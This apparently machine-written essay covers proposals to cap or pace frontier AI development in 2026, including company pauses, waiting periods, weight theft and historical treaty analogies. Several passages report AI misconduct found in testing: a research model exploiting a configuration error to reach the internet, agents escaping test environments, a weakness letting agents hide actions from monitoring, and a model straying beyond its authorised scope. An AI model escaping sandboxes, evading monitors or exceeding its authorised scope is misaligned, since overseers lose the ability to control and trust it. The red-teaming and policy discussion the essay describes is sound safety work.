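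Fear of a disaster works differently. Suppose a race by either side creates a danger that lowers each side's payoff by 2 points, and a second racer adds no further danger. Breaking the cap alone now gives A 2 points, less than the 3 it gets if both sides keep the cap. If B breaks the cap, however, A gets −1 by breaking it too and −2 by keeping it, so A will want to do whatever it expects B to do. With these numbers, A should keep the cap if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to keep it. Inspections help here even without penalties, because they let A see what B is doing. But both sides have to fear the disaster, because if B thinks the danger is imaginary, it still does best by breaking the cap.

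### What companies promised and did in 2026

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did. It removed this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer in the game would do the same if it expected its rival to break the cap.

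Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, cites a post by Amodei saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

OpenAI's pauses mostly followed incidents. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, which it announced in August after the attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

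In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments, and it fixed the flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

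OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release limits what customers can use, but the company still has the model.

The broadest promises came on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Employees of leading AI companies also published an open letter on pacing,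 but it does not bind their employers.

A company can let evaluators in whatever its rivals do, but it loses ground if it slows down alone. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Release dates don't reveal how fast a company is training its next model, but such frequent releases give rivals little reason to think everyone has slowed.

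On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, which no court can enforce. The administration met the companies again on 3 December and set target dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum internal controls, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. An auditor could make cheating easier to detect, but these milestones do not limit how capable a model may be, and there is no penalty for missing them.

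### Anthropic's six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, explains why pretraining of the company's next model moved from November to January. A passage quoted by StanislavKrym calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by waiting six weeks.

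Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay in pre-training its next model if its safety measures were not good enough by January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. These staff moves are harder to dismiss than an essay, because those people would otherwise have been making Anthropic's models more capable.

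Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait about 60 to 90 days and allowing a regulator to extend the period. He hopes this will keep AI from building its own successors without human involvement and give people time to study each model.

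Suppose a company would otherwise produce a new generation of its AI model every 120 days, with each generation helping to build the next. A 14-day waiting period would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day period by at most 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait. A waiting period also sets no ceiling on capability, since the company could keep producing new generations at the slower pace.

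Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can check the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. But Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a filing for its stock market listing on 26 October. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. Securities law, though not written for AI safety, provided a penalty that the company's safety pledges lacked.

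### OpenAI's movable ceiling

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a capability cap a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* describes a flexible limit on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would have several levels, and before moving up, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the risks at the next level. It would start by showing that people could see and understand what the model was doing.

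OpenAI suggests measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons hard. For example, one model might treat "takeover" as a single token and give it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another might split it into "take" and "over" and give each part 1/4, for a perplexity of 4, although both models gave the whole word a probability of 1/16.

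Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far a machine exceeds people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small models of the time. A regulator who set the cap at human performance on this task would have to ban models that nobody considers dangerous.

OpenAI wants the whole industry to adopt common safety rules, because a careful company would otherwise lose to a reckless one. But UA.News points out that OpenAI did not specify the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. Amodei's plan is more specific about enforcement. He wants Congress to supply both the inspector and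 the fine in the game, with regulators who could stop a company from training, using or releasing a model.

### A paused model can be stolen

Christiano worries that a developer who keeps to the cap would lose its lead, contrary to what the game has assumed so far. In the interview with Patel, he said that if a company built a very powerful system and delayed releasing it for safety, there was a good chance that somebody would steal or leak the system or the methods behind it. China could take a model while AI research was rapidly accelerating, and the American company would then feel unable to slow down even if its models were going wrong.

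A long pause gives thieves more time to steal a model. If the chance of theft is 5% a month, it reaches 46% over a year, and even at 1% a month it reaches 11%. A company that never paused would face thieves too, but its models would keep improving, so a stolen copy would soon be out of date. During a pause, a thief could catch up with the leader and then overtake it.

The commentary on thezvi agrees that theft of a model's weights could turn a comfortable lead into a close race against someone less able to handle the model safely. It says the weights are almost impossible to protect from a government if the model runs on commercial cloud services across much of the world, while a model kept inside one company has at least some chance of staying secure. But it argues that people worry too much about rivals catching up without theft, even if the leading American companies paused for a long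 time.

Christiano therefore wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Algorithms are especially easy to take because an employee might remember the idea that made a model possible, whereas the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up a terabyte at 8 bits each. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his lectures, Christiano says developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management "to hit the brakes later when it counts". His third lecture covered transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

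Anthropic has adopted part of this advice. According to UA.News, it trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing outside software with its own. It postponed a large training run but let smaller research continue, whereas Christiano would stop the algorithmic research. His version would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors can see a data centre or measure its electricity use but can't easily tell whether a researcher has had a new idea. In the game, this makes *p* small, so the penalty would have to be very large.

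### What earlier limits relied on

Biologists once agreed to stop a promising line of research and mostly kept their word. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists around the world not to do certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. The full moratorium lasted about seven months, until about 140 scientists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced most of it with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

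The scientists at Asilomar were better placed to keep to a limit than AI companies are. Most were academics who depended on public grants, so the US National Institutes of Health could enforce its later guidelines by withholding money. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so a laboratory that waited seven months risked losing credit for a discovery but not a trillion-dollar market. The scientists also knew roughly how to use the time they gained, because containment was already a familiar practice in microbiology. Nobody yet knows how to contain an AI system much more intelligent than the people controlling it.

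Nuclear treaties are a closer comparison for competition between countries. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Both governments had long feared nuclear war, and they could monitor missile silos and bomber bases by satellite. But the inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

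The comparison between warhead limits and a cap on AI fails in several ways. A thief who gets a model's weights can make as many copies as there are computers to run them, but can't copy a stolen warhead. Countries can use nuclear power without building bombs, but companies often sell programmers a model that could also help an attacker break into computers. Under the warhead limit, each side could still have destroyed the other many times over, so hiding a few extra warheads would have gained it little. A country that secretly built the first superintelligence might gain a great deal, and threats of retaliation work worst when cheating could bring such a large gain.

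Biological weapons show what can happen when a treaty has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them, and then secretly expanded its programme, as Russia admitted in 1992. Training a large model leaves more evidence than running a biological laboratory because it needs so many chips and so much power, but that advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

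### What a cap would cost

A cap that worked would also delay useful inventions. Roughly 60 million people die each year, and a very capable AI system might help to cure some of the diseases responsible. Suppose such a system could save ten million lives in its first year, which is a generous guess, and a one-year delay meant those people died. They would make up 0.125% of the eight billion people alive. If the delay reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, it would on average prevent more deaths among people alive today than it caused.

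This calculation favours delay if even modest estimates of the danger are right and the delay reduces that danger. If a pause let a less careful developer take the lead, people could lose the cures and face a greater risk. BetaKit reports that Christiano himself mentioned the risks of not using AI systems while other people, companies and countries do. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible would also have no reason to accept the delay.

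Whoever enforces a cap gains power too. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, told critics of Amodei's plan that its weak point is the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could shut it down. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow might also protect those companies from new competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, doubts this is happening, because industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, while the argument over AI is very public.

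A government could also cap everyone else's systems and exempt its own army or intelligence services. Citizens would then be safer from companies' mistakes but less protected from the state. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who rejects the idea that superintelligence is coming and says the danger is "technofascists", not software. People who fear rulers more than machines would need a cap that also binds governments, which are the hardest parties to fine.

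In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) list ten ways that making an AI system safe might wrong it, if there is a real chance that the system has interests of its own. One is "wrongful stunting", a term they borrow from Bostrom. Most people would think it wrong to give a healthy child a drug that kept her from learning to reason, even if she stayed content and was easier to look after. If an AI system mattered morally in the way a child does, deliberately weakening its mind could be wrong for similar reasons.

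Their main example is Emma, a simulated human mind built from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. In the story, governments react to a series of disasters in the 2030s by banning models more advanced than one called GPT-7. The ban holds for decades. By 2080 a company is building Emma, which the ban allows because the research involves no model that scores as more advanced than GPT-7 on the relevant benchmarks. Her developers confine her, watch her and change her goals in the name of safety.

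The objection is stronger against some caps than others. Removing abilities from a mind like Emma's would take something from her. Training a small model instead of a large one doesn't obviously wrong anybody, since the larger mind never existed, although one could still ask whether it is right to create a mind designed to be limited. Bradley and Saad argue for delaying the creation of systems that may matter morally until people know how to treat them properly, not for building powerful systems and leaving them free. Such a delay would itself require a limit on what developers build.

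### A permanent limit or a delay?

People who agree that AI should slow down can disagree about whether to ever allow superintelligence. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligence but pause other advanced AI only until federal safety rules exist. OpenAI's ceiling would rise as safety methods improved, so it could eventually allow any level of intelligence.

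Amodei thinks a full stop is neither possible nor desirable. He wants the benefits of AI, doesn't want authoritarian countries to build it first, and believes it can be made safe, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. The blogger Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This belief matters because Amodei's measures gain weeks or months, which makes sense if alignment is mainly a matter of careful work on methods that companies already have.

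Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects the work to take much longer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

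In the version of the game with shared fear, pausing first could make China more confident that the United States would keep a cap. It would fail if Chinese leaders saw the pause as a chance to get ahead. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about existential risk, and that giving up on international policy so early was "a loser attitude". He may be right, but a government would also want inspectors to check that China was keeping to the cap.

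If both sides know that a temporary cap ends next December, neither can punish the other for cheating in the last month, so each has a reason to start early. They could also stockpile chips while they wait. Training compute has recently grown four to five times a year, and at that rate two years of stockpiling would allow the first training run after the cap to be 16 to 25 times larger than the last one before it. Tying the end of the cap to evidence of safety instead of a date would avoid the countdown, but somebody would have to judge the evidence. Anthropic will have to make such a judgment in January, when it decides whether its own security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining, and the longer it delays, the more it loses.
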